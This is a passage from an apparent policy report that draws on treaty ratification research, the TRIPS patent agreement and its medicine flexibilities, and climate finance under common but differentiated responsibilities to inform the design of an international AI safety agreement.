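| Precise targets (left) or a "hard" treaty (right) | −30% | −24% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +35% |
| Assistance for developing countries only | +648% | +73% |
| Concerns a global public good | −45% | −42% |

The 648 per cent estimate is too large to take literally. It implies about seven and a half times as many ratifications, which would take a treaty with 30 members to about 225, more than the roughly 200 states in the world. Famous UN agreements such as the climate convention and the Montreal Protocol all offer help to developing countries, so the estimate probably partly reflects the difference between famous treaties and obscure ones.

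The estimate by Spilker and Koubi is more believable. Countries ratified in fewer than 1 per cent of the treaty-years they examined, so even 73 per cent higher odds of ratification add little in any one year, though the effect builds up over decades. Their coefficients also imply that the odds are about a third higher for a hard treaty with assistance for developing countries than for a soft treaty without it, so assistance can more than make up for strictness.

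The effect of assistance was stronger among the poorest countries, as the theory predicts. But both studies record only whether a treaty offers assistance, so a large fund counts the same as a modest training programme. Negotiators therefore cannot use the data to work out how much to pay.

There is weaker evidence that flexibility provisions, which let a country depart from the general rule under stated conditions, encourage ratification. Koubi and colleagues cite three works, including von Stein's, for the view that more countries ratify treaties with flexibility provisions and escape clauses. But von Stein found that one flexibility mechanism clearly helped ratification, while a second tended to hinder it. Bellelli and colleagues also warn against generalising from von Stein's study, which covers only two treaties, the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

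Koubi and colleagues found that countries were more likely to ratify environmental treaties that gave non-governmental organisations (NGOs) the right to attend treaty meetings. Their data covered 154 countries and 178 agreements from 1950 to 2011. They think NGOs supply expertise, explain the agreement to voters and make it seem more legitimate.

### Which countries ratify

Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, scored 192 nations on their participation in 22 major environmental agreements negotiated between 1946 and 1999. They used ordinary regression and path analysis, which traces how one factor works through others, to explain the differences between countries. Their full model accounts for about 76 per cent of the variation in participation, though missing data reduced the sample to as few as 98 countries.

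The number of NGOs in a country was the best predictor of ratification. Roberts and colleagues trace this to economic structure, arguing that countries dependent on a few raw exports tend to have weaker civil societies and less accountable governments. They estimate the total effect of a narrow export base at −0.59, meaning that a country one standard deviation more dependent on a few exports scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower on ratification.

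This estimate is fragile. The direct effect of a narrow export base was positive, at 0.30, and the total effect is negative only because of indirect effects, mainly through NGOs. The factors are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

Roberts and colleagues also found that a country's environmental vulnerability made almost no difference to whether it ratified environmental treaties, so exposure to the dangers of AI may not be enough to make a government sign an AI treaty. They suggest that poor countries may lack the money and staff to attend drafting meetings, may think it unjust to give up growth for problems that others caused, and may be frustrated by rich countries' unkept promises of aid.

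Ties to other countries also influence whether a government ratifies a treaty. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (2010) covers 180 countries and 255 treaties, with the number ratified ranging from eight for Bhutan to 132 for France. International links generally encouraged ratification more than domestic factors such as income and democracy did, although closer integration into world trade discouraged it.

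In Spilker and Koubi's data, the number of countries that had already ratified had the largest effect of any factor. Moving from the lowest number to the highest raised a country's chance of ratifying in a given year by about 10 percentage points. If governments follow one another, it would be worth paying extra for early signatures from influential developing countries. But the same pattern could appear without any copying, because a treaty with attractive terms would win many members both early and late.

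### What ratification data cannot show

A country can ratify a treaty without changing its behaviour. Spilker and Koubi say that only countries that share an agreement's goals will enter it, and such countries might have done what it requires anyway. A state with no large data centres loses little by ratifying a limit on them. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers would need to know what its members would have done without it, which ratification records do not show.

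The link between assistance and membership has a similar problem. Bernauer and colleagues point out that negotiators are most likely to include assistance when they need both rich and poor countries to join, so assistance may partly be a sign that a treaty was meant for everyone. The usual remedy is to find a factor that influences a treaty's design but has no other effect on ratification. They would have needed one for each of eight design features, which they considered impossible. They found similar results when they separately analyzed rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. This makes it less likely that one powerful group's preferences explain the findings, but it does not solve the problem with assistance.

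The data probably understate how much strict duties deter countries from joining, because negotiators often soften a text to win members before anyone votes on it, and the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. As Bellelli and colleagues note, the studies also treat each ratification as independent, but joining one agreement can rule out joining a competing one. Rival American and Chinese groupings on AI could force countries to make that choice.

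Spilker and Koubi expect their results on environmental treaties to apply to human rights treaties, but less to areas where members can punish a breach in kind. A country gains nothing by responding to a neighbour's pollution with more of its own. Members of an AI agreement could respond to a breach by withholding chips or resuming their own restricted training, so the results may be a weaker guide to AI agreements.

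## Rules accepted in exchange for trade: the TRIPS agreement on patents

The nearest precedent for asking developing countries to accept costly rules about technology is the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 1995. Almost every WTO member must now grant patents lasting at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicines. Before TRIPS, many developing countries granted no product patents on medicines, and India had built a large industry making cheap copies. Like the country in the worked example, these countries stood to lose by joining. The United States and Europe changed their incentives by offering trade and threatening to withhold it.

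### How the opponents came to sign

Governments negotiated TRIPS in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which opened in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Earlier rounds had mostly cut tariffs. This time the United States also wanted rules on services, investment and intellectual property, and a small group of developing countries led by Brazil and India resisted. Ostry (2006), a former Canadian ambassador for multilateral trade negotiations, calls the settlement a "Grand Bargain" in *The World Trade Organization*. Rich countries agreed to open their markets to farm goods and labour-intensive manufactures, especially textiles and clothing, and developing countries accepted the new rules.

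India wanted the trade benefits on offer. In September 1989 its negotiator, A. V. Ganesan, said that India's main interests were textiles, clothing and agriculture, along with better access for its manufactured exports, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1989).

The United States made the threats under Section 301 of its trade law, which allows the government to raise tariffs on countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. In 1988 it imposed 100 per cent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. The same year Congress added "Special 301", aimed at countries with weak intellectual property laws, and in 1989 the United States put India on the Special 301 list. Watal (2025), who negotiated on intellectual property for India, recalls that the Indian government did not begin to analyse intellectual property seriously as a trade matter until 1989.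 SUNS reported that in July 1989 Ganesan told other negotiators that India had serious doubts about the usefulness of the talks while bilateral threats continued. By September Ganesan and a colleague were denying that American threats had softened India's position. Ostry writes that Section 301 worked on Brazil and left India isolated.

The last step was to make the results a "single undertaking", so a country had to accept all the agreements or none. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT and join the WTO, after which they would owe their tariff concessions only to WTO members. A government that rejected TRIPS would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, including access it already had. Ostry describes this as a take-it-or-leave-it choice with no "escape hatches" for developing countries.

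### Bargain or coercion?

Ostry's term suggests an exchange, though she thinks developing countries got so little that "Bum Deal" would be a better name. Drahos and Braithwaite, in *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, see hardly any exchange in the agreement. In their account, a small group of Americans captured their country's trade policy and drafted the principles with European and Japanese companies. The United States, they say, then used its trade power to crush resistance. Drahos (2000), in *Developing Countries and International Intellectual Property Standard-Setting*, blames American and European "webs of coercion" for developing countries' lack of influence over such rules. The political scientist Susan Sell also stresses the role of American corporations and trade threats.

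The drafting history supports this reading. Ostry reports that American legal experts wrote a detailed proposal, that an American business committee persuaded its European and Japanese counterparts to present it in Geneva in 1988, and that the final agreement closely resembled it. The timing of India's sudden interest in the subject is also consistent with this reading.

Other evidence points to a real exchange. Ostry quotes a participant from a developing country who reportedly said, "TRIPS was part of a package in which we got agriculture". India also won transition periods for patents. According to Watal, Ganesan was mainly responsible for accepting the scope of product patents and then negotiated these periods. Malik's *From Aversion to Affinity* attributes India's change of position to combined domestic and foreign pressure.

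The right reading depends on the alternative to which TRIPS is compared. By 1994, refusing to sign meant losing existing trade rights, so signing was sensible and looks like a bargain compared with refusing. But many developing countries probably accepted a large burden for a modest gain, compared with a world in which nobody had proposed TRIPS.

The trade gains were disappointing. Importing countries promised to end their textile quotas by 2005 but kept most of them until late in the period, and competition from China then more than cancelled the benefit. Progress on agriculture was limited. Finger and Nogués add in *The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome* that the two sides exchanged different kinds of concessions. Lower import barriers benefit the country that lowers them as well as its suppliers, whereas the new domestic regulations were expensive to introduce and could harm the countries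 that adopted them.

Some governments hardly knew what they were accepting. African countries took very little part in the round, and Ostry cites a former delegate whose team in Geneva received two instructions from its capital during the whole negotiation.

Many developing countries also hoped that a common agreement would protect them from American pressure. Picciotto (2002), in *Defending the Public Interest in TRIPS and the WTO*, argued that without TRIPS they would be even more exposed to unilateral sanctions and coerced bilateral deals. But the protection was weak. In GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue*, Drahos points out that after TRIPS the United States continued to review countries under Section 301 and seek bilateral intellectual property agreements.

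### The concessions in the text

The simplest concession to developing countries was extra time to comply. They had five years from January 1995, and until 2005 to introduce product patents in fields where they had granted none. India used the full ten years for medicines. But it had to accept patent applications from 1995 and keep them in a queue, so a medicine invented during the ten years could still gain protection at the end. The deadlines did not depend on whether a country had received help, unlike some duties in the WTO's later Trade Facilitation Agreement.

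The least developed countries got longer to comply. WTO members have extended their general exemption three times, most recently to 1 July 2034, according to *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2026). A separate exemption lets these countries refuse to grant or enforce medicine patents until at least 2033. A country that becomes richer and leaves the category before then loses this right, even if it has no drug industry.

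Article 31 allows compulsory licences, under which a government lets someone make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent, usually for a reasonable fee. The applicant must normally try to get a voluntary licence first, but governments may waive this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use, such as supplying state hospitals. Goods made under the licence must mainly supply the domestic market. This condition later caused trouble, because a country with no drug factories could issue a licence and find nobody able to fill the order.

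Countries may also decide whether to allow parallel imports. These are genuine products that the patent holder has sold abroad and that a trader brings in without the holder's permission. They save money only if the patent holder charges less in another country.

Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, so that these can create "a sound and viable technological base". The exemptions, by contrast, require only restraint from developed countries.

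### HIV medicines and the Doha Declaration

HIV was the first serious test of the exemptions. By the late 1990s effective antiretroviral medicines existed, but they were expensive and widely patented. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) describes how patent holders threatened legal action against agencies in sub-Saharan Africa that supplied cheaper generic copies.

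In November 2001 a WTO ministerial conference adopted the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It confirmed that countries could use compulsory licences and other flexibilities to protect health. It also freed the least developed countries from granting or enforcing medicine patents, at first until 2016. Apart from this exemption, the declaration mostly clarified rights that countries already had, but agencies and suppliers could now cite it when they feared a lawsuit. Donors then added money, and the Global Fund, which finances treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, encouraged the countries it supported to use the flexibilities and buy at the lowest price.

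By 2008 generics made up 95 per cent of donor-funded antiretrovirals by volume. Most came from India, where nobody held patents on these drugs, so India's grace period helped patients in many other countries. Some companies began to offer voluntary licences, often because a government had threatened a compulsory one. From 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool negotiated such licences for many countries at once, which made most new exemptions for HIV unnecessary. In 2016, 93 per cent of people taking antiretrovirals used generics.

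Patents still made a large difference to the price of other medicines. *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (Correa, 2018) gives the example of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C treatment that could cost up to $84,000 per patient where a patent protected it, against an expected price of less than $300 where no valid patent applied.

### Export licences and the COVID-19 decision

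The Doha ministers postponed the problem of countries that cannot make medicines. WTO members agreed a waiver in 2003 and turned it into Article 31bis in 2017, so far the only amendment to TRIPS. The article lets a country issue a compulsory licence for export to an eligible importer. Countries have completed the procedure only once, when a Canadian manufacturer supplied a three-drug HIV combination to Rwanda. The case dates from 2007, and Dunn and colleagues say it took nearly four years.

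Much of the difficulty in importing medicines under the TRIPS compulsory licensing system comes from the exporting country's own law. In 2021 Bolivia tried to obtain a COVID-19 vaccine made in Canada. Canadian law allows export licences only for products on a set list, which did not include the vaccine, and the request failed. TRIPS does not require such a list. Many rich countries have also opted out of importing under the system, so they could not obtain medicines through it even in an emergency.

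Not every member has ratified the amendment, so neighbouring countries can operate under different versions of the treaty. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of Côte d'Ivoire, where the amended text applied, and Ghana, where the original did.

COVID-19 restarted the argument on a larger scale. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked for a broad waiver of TRIPS rules on vaccines, tests and treatments. On 17 June 2022 ministers adopted a much narrower decision, which made compulsory licensing easier for vaccines alone. Members had not yet decided whether to widen it when 't Hoen (2023) advised American trade officials in *Investigation No. 332–596, COVID–19 Diagnostics and Therapeutics*, and they later failed to agree.

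WTO members were still discussing the decision at a TRIPS meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Some called it late and limited in scope, and one said that bureaucratic burdens had discouraged its use. Others replied that strong patent protection had helped companies develop vaccines quickly.

### How often countries used the exemptions

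't Hoen and colleagues tested many writers' assumption that countries seldom used the flexibilities, using a database that covers 2001 to 2016 and that they began compiling in 2007. They counted an "instance" when a government announced that it intended to use a flexibility, someone applied for one, a government used one, or a government declared that no relevant patent existed in its territory. They found 176 instances and had primary sources for 164 of them, including licences, letters from procurement agencies and notices to the WTO.

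The 176 instances came from 89 countries. Of the instances, 100 concerned compulsory licences, including those for government use, and governments put 81 of those licences into effect. HIV and related diseases accounted for 137 instances and cancer for only 12. Most instances happened quietly, as part of routine purchasing. In 26 instances, a government told the supplier that no patent applied, although one did in 22 of them.

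This is good evidence that governments used the flexibilities, but it does not show how many patients benefited. The database counts an announcement about one drug the same as an exemption covering every medicine. It also cannot include licences that a government considered but was afraid to announce.

Dunn and colleagues, whose team includes 't Hoen, searched medical and legal databases to extend the count to 2024.

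| Flexibility | Instances, 2001–2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence for local supply | 144 | Governments carried out 90 |
| Compulsory licence for export | 5 | Governments carried out 1 |
| Medicines exemption for least developed countries | 46 | No approval or notice required |
| Research exception | 3 | Count incomplete |
| Parallel import | 1 | Count incomplete |

Governments carried out about 70 per cent of the compulsory licences counted for 2001 to 2016 but only a third of the 36 counted since, though a quarter of those 36 were still pending. Rich countries' share of compulsory licensing cases rose from 15 per cent in 2005–2014 to 54 per cent in 2015–2024, partly because patients were demanding expensive treatments for cancer and rare diseases.

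A government's attempt to issue a compulsory licence can have an effect even if it never issues one. Of the 49 attempts that failed, 23 ended because the patent holder offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence.

Foreign pressure deterred some governments from issuing licences. The United States and the European Union reacted harshly to licences in Brazil, India and Thailand. After India licensed a cancer medicine in 2012, the US trade office opened a special review of the country. In 2016 Colombia considered a licence for imatinib, another cancer drug. Switzerland and the United States pressed it not to issue one, and American officials threatened to withdraw financial support for Colombia's peace process.

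Countries also face more ordinary obstacles. Some national laws are needlessly complex or leave the licensing decision to the highest level of government, where it is more likely to become political. Some countries have no company that can make the drug. Separate legal protection for a medicine's test data can keep a generic off the market even after the government has licensed the patent.

### The promise of technology

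Developed countries reported almost nothing about Article 66.2 until Haiti asked for information in 1998. In 2003 the TRIPS Council, the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, told them to report in full every three years and send updates in between. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read every report from 1999 to 2007 to check whether each programme targeted least developed countries in the WTO and encouraged technology transfer. Even under a generous definition of technology transfer that included scholarships and support for education systems, only 64 of the 292 programmes, or 22 per cent, met both criteria.

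Governments interpreted the duty loosely. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where Moon counted no least developed countries. Australia listed about $300 million of governance assistance without saying how much of it, if any, involved technology. TRIPS doesn't define "developed country" or "technology transfer", and only five of the 22 reporting members defined technology transfer themselves. Only Sweden said that Article 66.2 had directly led to a particular programme.

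Moon (2011) updated the analysis in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* and again found little evidence of incentives beyond what rich countries would have offered anyway. These studies cannot measure the technology that companies actually transferred. But they rely on donors' own reports, and donors have reason to overstate their efforts.

The TRIPS Council still reviews the reports every year. In November 2026, members highlighted programmes on subjects from cybersecurity to fish farming, and WTO staff presented a tool for searching the reports. The tool should make the claims easier to check, but members still need to agree on what counts.

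### Arguments that TRIPS left open

The agreement also gave developing countries a chance to revisit its terms. Article 71.1 requires the TRIPS Council to review how the agreement has worked, first after the transition period ended in 2000 and then every two years. The Council has never carried out this review, according to *Towards a Development-Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (Syam, 2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The Council did examine the laws of 65 countries and territories one by one in 2000 and 2001.

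Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt and India asked for the overdue review in 2024. Developing countries wanted to study the effects on health, technology and development, while the United States, the European Union and other rich members wanted to compare how each country had applied the rules. Syam warns that such a comparison could become a compliance inspection and expose developing countries to more pressure. The disagreement had stalled the review as of January 2026.

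Developing countries also lost a protection in March 2026, when WTO ministers did not extend the long-standing suspension of "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS. In such a complaint, a country challenges a policy that breaks no rule but reduces a benefit it had expected. India wanted to keep the suspension and the United States wanted to end it, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). Governments had previously negotiated the suspension together with a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, which gave each side something to trade, but this time ministers did not extend the ban either.

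A country might now try to challenge a lawful compulsory licence, but *Pending the Moratorium* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) argues that members must first agree on the scope and procedure for such complaints.

### What a usable exemption from AI limits would need

An exemption in an AI safety agreement could fail in the same way as the export licences. Suppose the agreement let a university in Nairobi exceed the ceiling on training to build a medical model. The university would still need chips, and if American export law had no procedure for exempt buyers, the exemption would be of little use to it. The supplying countries would have to write the exemption into their own laws before anyone needed it, with a deadline for answering requests.

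Experience with medicines suggests that exemptions work better when they do not need case-by-case approval. The least developed countries can leave medicine patents unenforced without asking anyone. An AI agreement could likewise automatically exempt training runs below a set size, or the use of existing open-weight models. For larger exemptions, members would also need to promise not to punish countries that use them, since Colombia's legal right to issue a licence did not protect it from threats over its peace process. Exemptions should ideally end when a country has a working regulator and reliable access to compute, rather than on a fixed date that members must keep renegotiating.

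Exemptions from AI limits would be harder to grant than exemptions from drug patents. A compulsory licence costs the patent holder money, and a fee can make up part of the loss, but an unsafe AI exemption could harm people in other countries, and no fee would repair that harm. Frontier AI states would therefore have good reason to check larger projects one at a time, even though case-by-case approval is slow.

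Developing countries would also have less leverage. Drug companies offered discounts and licences partly because Indian factories could copy their products, but no developing country can copy an advanced AI chip. Open-weight models are closer to generic medicines, so a ban on new ones would weaken developing countries' position further.

### What an imposed deal costs later

Trade threats helped secure signatures and also produced changes in national law. TRIPS has lasted for more than 30 years, and most members apply it in full. Problems came when rich countries wanted something else from poorer ones. Ostry describes a serious divide between North and South after the Uruguay Round, and *TRIPs and Developing Countries*, written as governments prepared for the next round, reports that resentment of TRIPS was already worsening the mood. The stalled review suggests that the two sides still disagree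 about what the agreement was for. It is hard to know how much of this comes from how the United States and Europe obtained consent, because WTO members are deadlocked on many subjects and their commercial interests in patents would differ anyway.

Resentment would probably do more damage to an AI agreement than to TRIPS. Drug companies look for breaches of their patents and go to court themselves, so patent rules can work in a country whose government dislikes them. No company has a similar reason to look for a hidden data centre, so the search would fall to local officials. A government that had signed under threat could pass every required law and still give those officials little help. It could also refuse to agree when other members next wanted to tighten the limits.

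## Different duties for rich and poor countries: the climate treaties

TRIPS gave developing countries extra time, but most of them ended up under the same rules as everyone else. The climate treaties went further and for years set emissions targets for rich countries but none for developing countries. This helped bring almost every government into the climate regime, but it also helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the one climate treaty with binding numerical targets.

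### The principle and its two grounds

Common but differentiated responsibilities is the principle that all states share a duty to act on a global problem, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capability. Governments wrote it into two texts at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 7 of the non-binding *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* bases this on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The binding UN climate convention added "respective capabilities" and said that developed countries should take the lead. Its preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, notes that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries and that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low.

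There are two grounds for asking more of rich countries: they caused most of the problem, and they have the money and technology to deal with it. In 1992 both applied to nearly the same countries, and few people separated them. Down To Earth's *The final package* (1992), an Indian summary, gave both in a single sentence.

In other cases, a country's past contribution to emissions does not match its capability to help. South Korea has become rich but contributed little to past emissions, while Ukraine has a long history of heavy industry and little money. The two grounds also have different legal overtones, because past contribution suggests a debt, while capability suggests only that a country is well placed to help. At Rio, the United States formally rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied an American obligation or liability.

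### Fixed lists and Kyoto's targets

The convention applied the principle by listing countries. Annex I named the rich countries and the former Soviet bloc. Annex II named only the rich countries, which had to help pay other countries' costs. Members on neither list counted as developing countries. According to IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, Article 4.1 sets out the duties of all members and Article 4.2 the additional duties of Annex I countries. All members had to compile inventories of their emissions and draw up climate programmes. Annex I countries were also supposed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carried out their duties would depend on how much money and technology they received.

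Those terms gave most governments little reason to stay out of the treaty. A UN introduction to it, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, counts 165 signatories by June 1993 and 192 ratifications by August 2008.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave about three dozen industrialised countries binding emissions targets, which together required a cut of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the period 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and they could earn money by hosting projects that reduced emissions and selling the resulting credits to countries with targets.

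In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for rich countries unless the agreement also set specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators feared that factories would move to China, India or Mexico, and that American jobs and emissions would move with them. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, because ratification required a two-thirds majority there. President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001 and complained that it exempted China and India.

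It is hard to say how much the exemption mattered. The resolution had two conditions, and even a treaty that bound China might have failed the one on economic harm. But the exemption let senators who disliked the treaty's cost argue against it on grounds of fairness, and no senator voted against the resolution.

The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, though some bought credits to do so, and the former Soviet bloc's emissions had already fallen when its industry collapsed. Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Japan and Russia refused to take on targets for a second period.

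### Why the lists aged badly

In 1992 China emitted about half as much carbon dioxide as the United States. It overtook the United States around 2006 and now emits more than twice as much. Its place on the lists has not changed, because members can move a country between annexes only with that country's approval, and few governments agree to take on extra duties. Türkiye asked for a change, and in 2001 the other members took it off the list of countries that pay.

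The results look odd today. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* still counts South Korea, Singapore, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as developing countries, and Greece and Latvia as developed ones. Some countries that the convention does not traditionally treat as contributors provide climate finance anyway, and Higgins (2026), in *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the "Usual Suspects"*, traced $102 billion to them. They pay voluntarily, and other countries cannot hold them to an amount.

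### Paris: every country writes its own pledge

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists. Every member must submit a national pledge and renew it every five years, but each government decides what to promise and has no legal duty to achieve it. The agreement keeps the principle but adds the qualification "in the light of different national circumstances", and it refers to developed and developing countries without defining either.

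The Senate still influenced the text. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt targets covering their whole economies. They had the word changed to "should", because a binding target might have required the Senate's approval. President Obama could then join without a Senate vote, and President Trump could later leave without one.

Membership is near-universal and duties are weak because governments write their own pledges and can join without promising more than they already planned. The theory of self-enforcing treaties predicts a similar result when many countries share a problem. The talks also run by consensus because the convention's rules of procedure are still a draft, so any text must be acceptable to both Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands.

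Current pledges would cut emissions by about 6 per cent by 2035, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) cites a UN assessment from October 2026 that puts warming this century at 2.6°C if countries other than the United States keep their pledges. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. Its defenders can point out that forecasts made before 2015 were considerably worse, but some of the improvement would have come without any treaty because solar and wind power became so cheap.

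Many pledges have two parts, a target the country will meet alone and a larger one that depends on outside help. Indonesia, for example, promised in 2022 to hold its 2030 emissions about 32 per cent below its forecast, or 43 per cent with international support. In 2020, Pieter Pauw and colleagues examined all 168 first-round pledges and found that most developing countries had attached such conditions, which were often too vague for anyone to tell when a donor had met them. Carrying out every conditional promise would also have cost more than the donors' main pledge of $100 billion a year, even if all of that money had gone to this purpose. When a country misses a conditional target, it is therefore unclear who is at fault, because the donor can say that the request was vague and the country can say that the money never came.

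### The $100 billion

In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. By the official count, they first met the target in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion, and reached $136.7 billion in 2024 (OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026)).

The official count mostly records what donors commit rather than what they pay. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) used record-matching software to link each commitment to its payments, and checked the matches against development banks' own data. They could trace less than half of the 2024 total.

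| Climate finance from developed countries, 2024 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Official total | 136.7 |
| Less export credits and private investment | −35.1 |
| Less public money missing from donors' project records | −11.9 |
| Less commitments in excess of payments | −29.2 |
| Payments traced (rounded) | 60.4 |

The $60.4 billion is better read as a minimum. Four development banks do not publish their payments for individual projects, and $13 billion to $16 billion of the last deduction is money that donors should pay in later years. Adding back both that money and the money missing from project records would bring the public total to about $88 billion at most. The OECD broke no rule by including private investment, since the 2009 promise allowed it. Developing countries are still entitled to feel short-changed, because a promise that counts loans, guarantees and private investment is much smaller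 than it sounds.

Most of the public climate finance is loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the recent growth to private finance and development banks rather than governments' direct aid. The OECD reports that total climate finance rose by about $21 billion between 2022 and 2024, while the amount reaching low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion. Rivera and colleagues found that one high-speed railway in India received more climate finance than all the off-grid solar and mini-grid projects in developing countries combined.

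### The $300 billion goal and the loss and damage fund

In Baku in November 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, the sum developing countries had wanted as the main goal. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the text an "optical illusion" and protested that the chair had declared it adopted before India could speak. India thought the amount was far too small and the date too late. It also objected that the wording let rich countries pass much of their responsibility to private investors and development banks.

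The accounting rules support part of this complaint. Under the old goal, the OECD counted only the share of development banks' finance that it attributed to rich countries, whereas under the new one governments may also count the share that rests on developing countries' own capital. In 2024 that additional share came to $20.8 billion of the banks' own finance and $6.6 billion of private investment they attracted. Including it would have brought the 2024 total to about $164 billion, more than half the new goal, without any increase in funding.

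But most donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and only five countries have announced new ones. Gabbatiss (2026) calculated in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that pledged public finance has dropped from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still announce new pledges, so the drop is not a forecast of spending, but it does mean that a finance ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka cannot count on the money when it plans.

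The fund for loss and damage, which covers harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to, is much smaller still. Governments agreed to create it in 2022, after decades of pressure from vulnerable countries, and formally set it up a year later. By 2025 donors had pledged roughly $800 million. A widely cited estimate puts developing countries' losses at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, so the pledges would cover about a day of those losses. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) reports that demand far exceeds funding four years on. The $20 million Nepal has claimed would cover 0.7 per cent of the cost of its floods, according to an analysis linked in Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

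The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries prepare for climate change, missed even its modest goal of $300 million a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026). Its one source of income besides voluntary donations, a 2 per cent levy on Kyoto's carbon credits, has raised only $222 million in total. No fund or committee has ever fixed what the rich countries owe, and climate donors decide for themselves how much to give. The ozone fund, by contrast, pays for agreed costs of compliance.

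### The climate regime in late 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). For the second year running, it sent no delegation to the annual summit. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that it has also stopped funding vulnerable countries. The United States has emitted more than any other country in history and is one of the richest, but it now accepts neither fact as a reason to do more than others.

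The remaining members met in Antalya in November and failed to agree on an overall political statement. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. Even so, their account shows that the South was divided, with some small island states and least developed countries siding with the EU and the Arab and African groups opposing it.

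Members also postponed a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation and failed to agree on guidance for future national pledges. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes widening rifts over equity and historical responsibility. Governments still disagree about what the principle requires, 34 years after Rio.

### Grading AI duties by compute instead of income

Several proposals for AI borrow from this model. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the climate principle and would base each country's duties on its level of development and technical capacity. Ullah and Sohail, in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, draw on the climate accords to argue for a binding treaty with tiered obligations.

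Income would be a poor way to sort countries. An AI safety agreement that reused the climate lists would give Greece heavier duties than China, and would exempt the United Arab Emirates from the same duties as Malawi. Compute is much closer to what the agreement is meant to control. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and Latin America together have 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. If duties rose with compute, most governments would have very little to do. Some researchers in the South already group countries in a similar way. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries into types by AI capability and gives Pacific island states and Caribbean nations as examples of one type.

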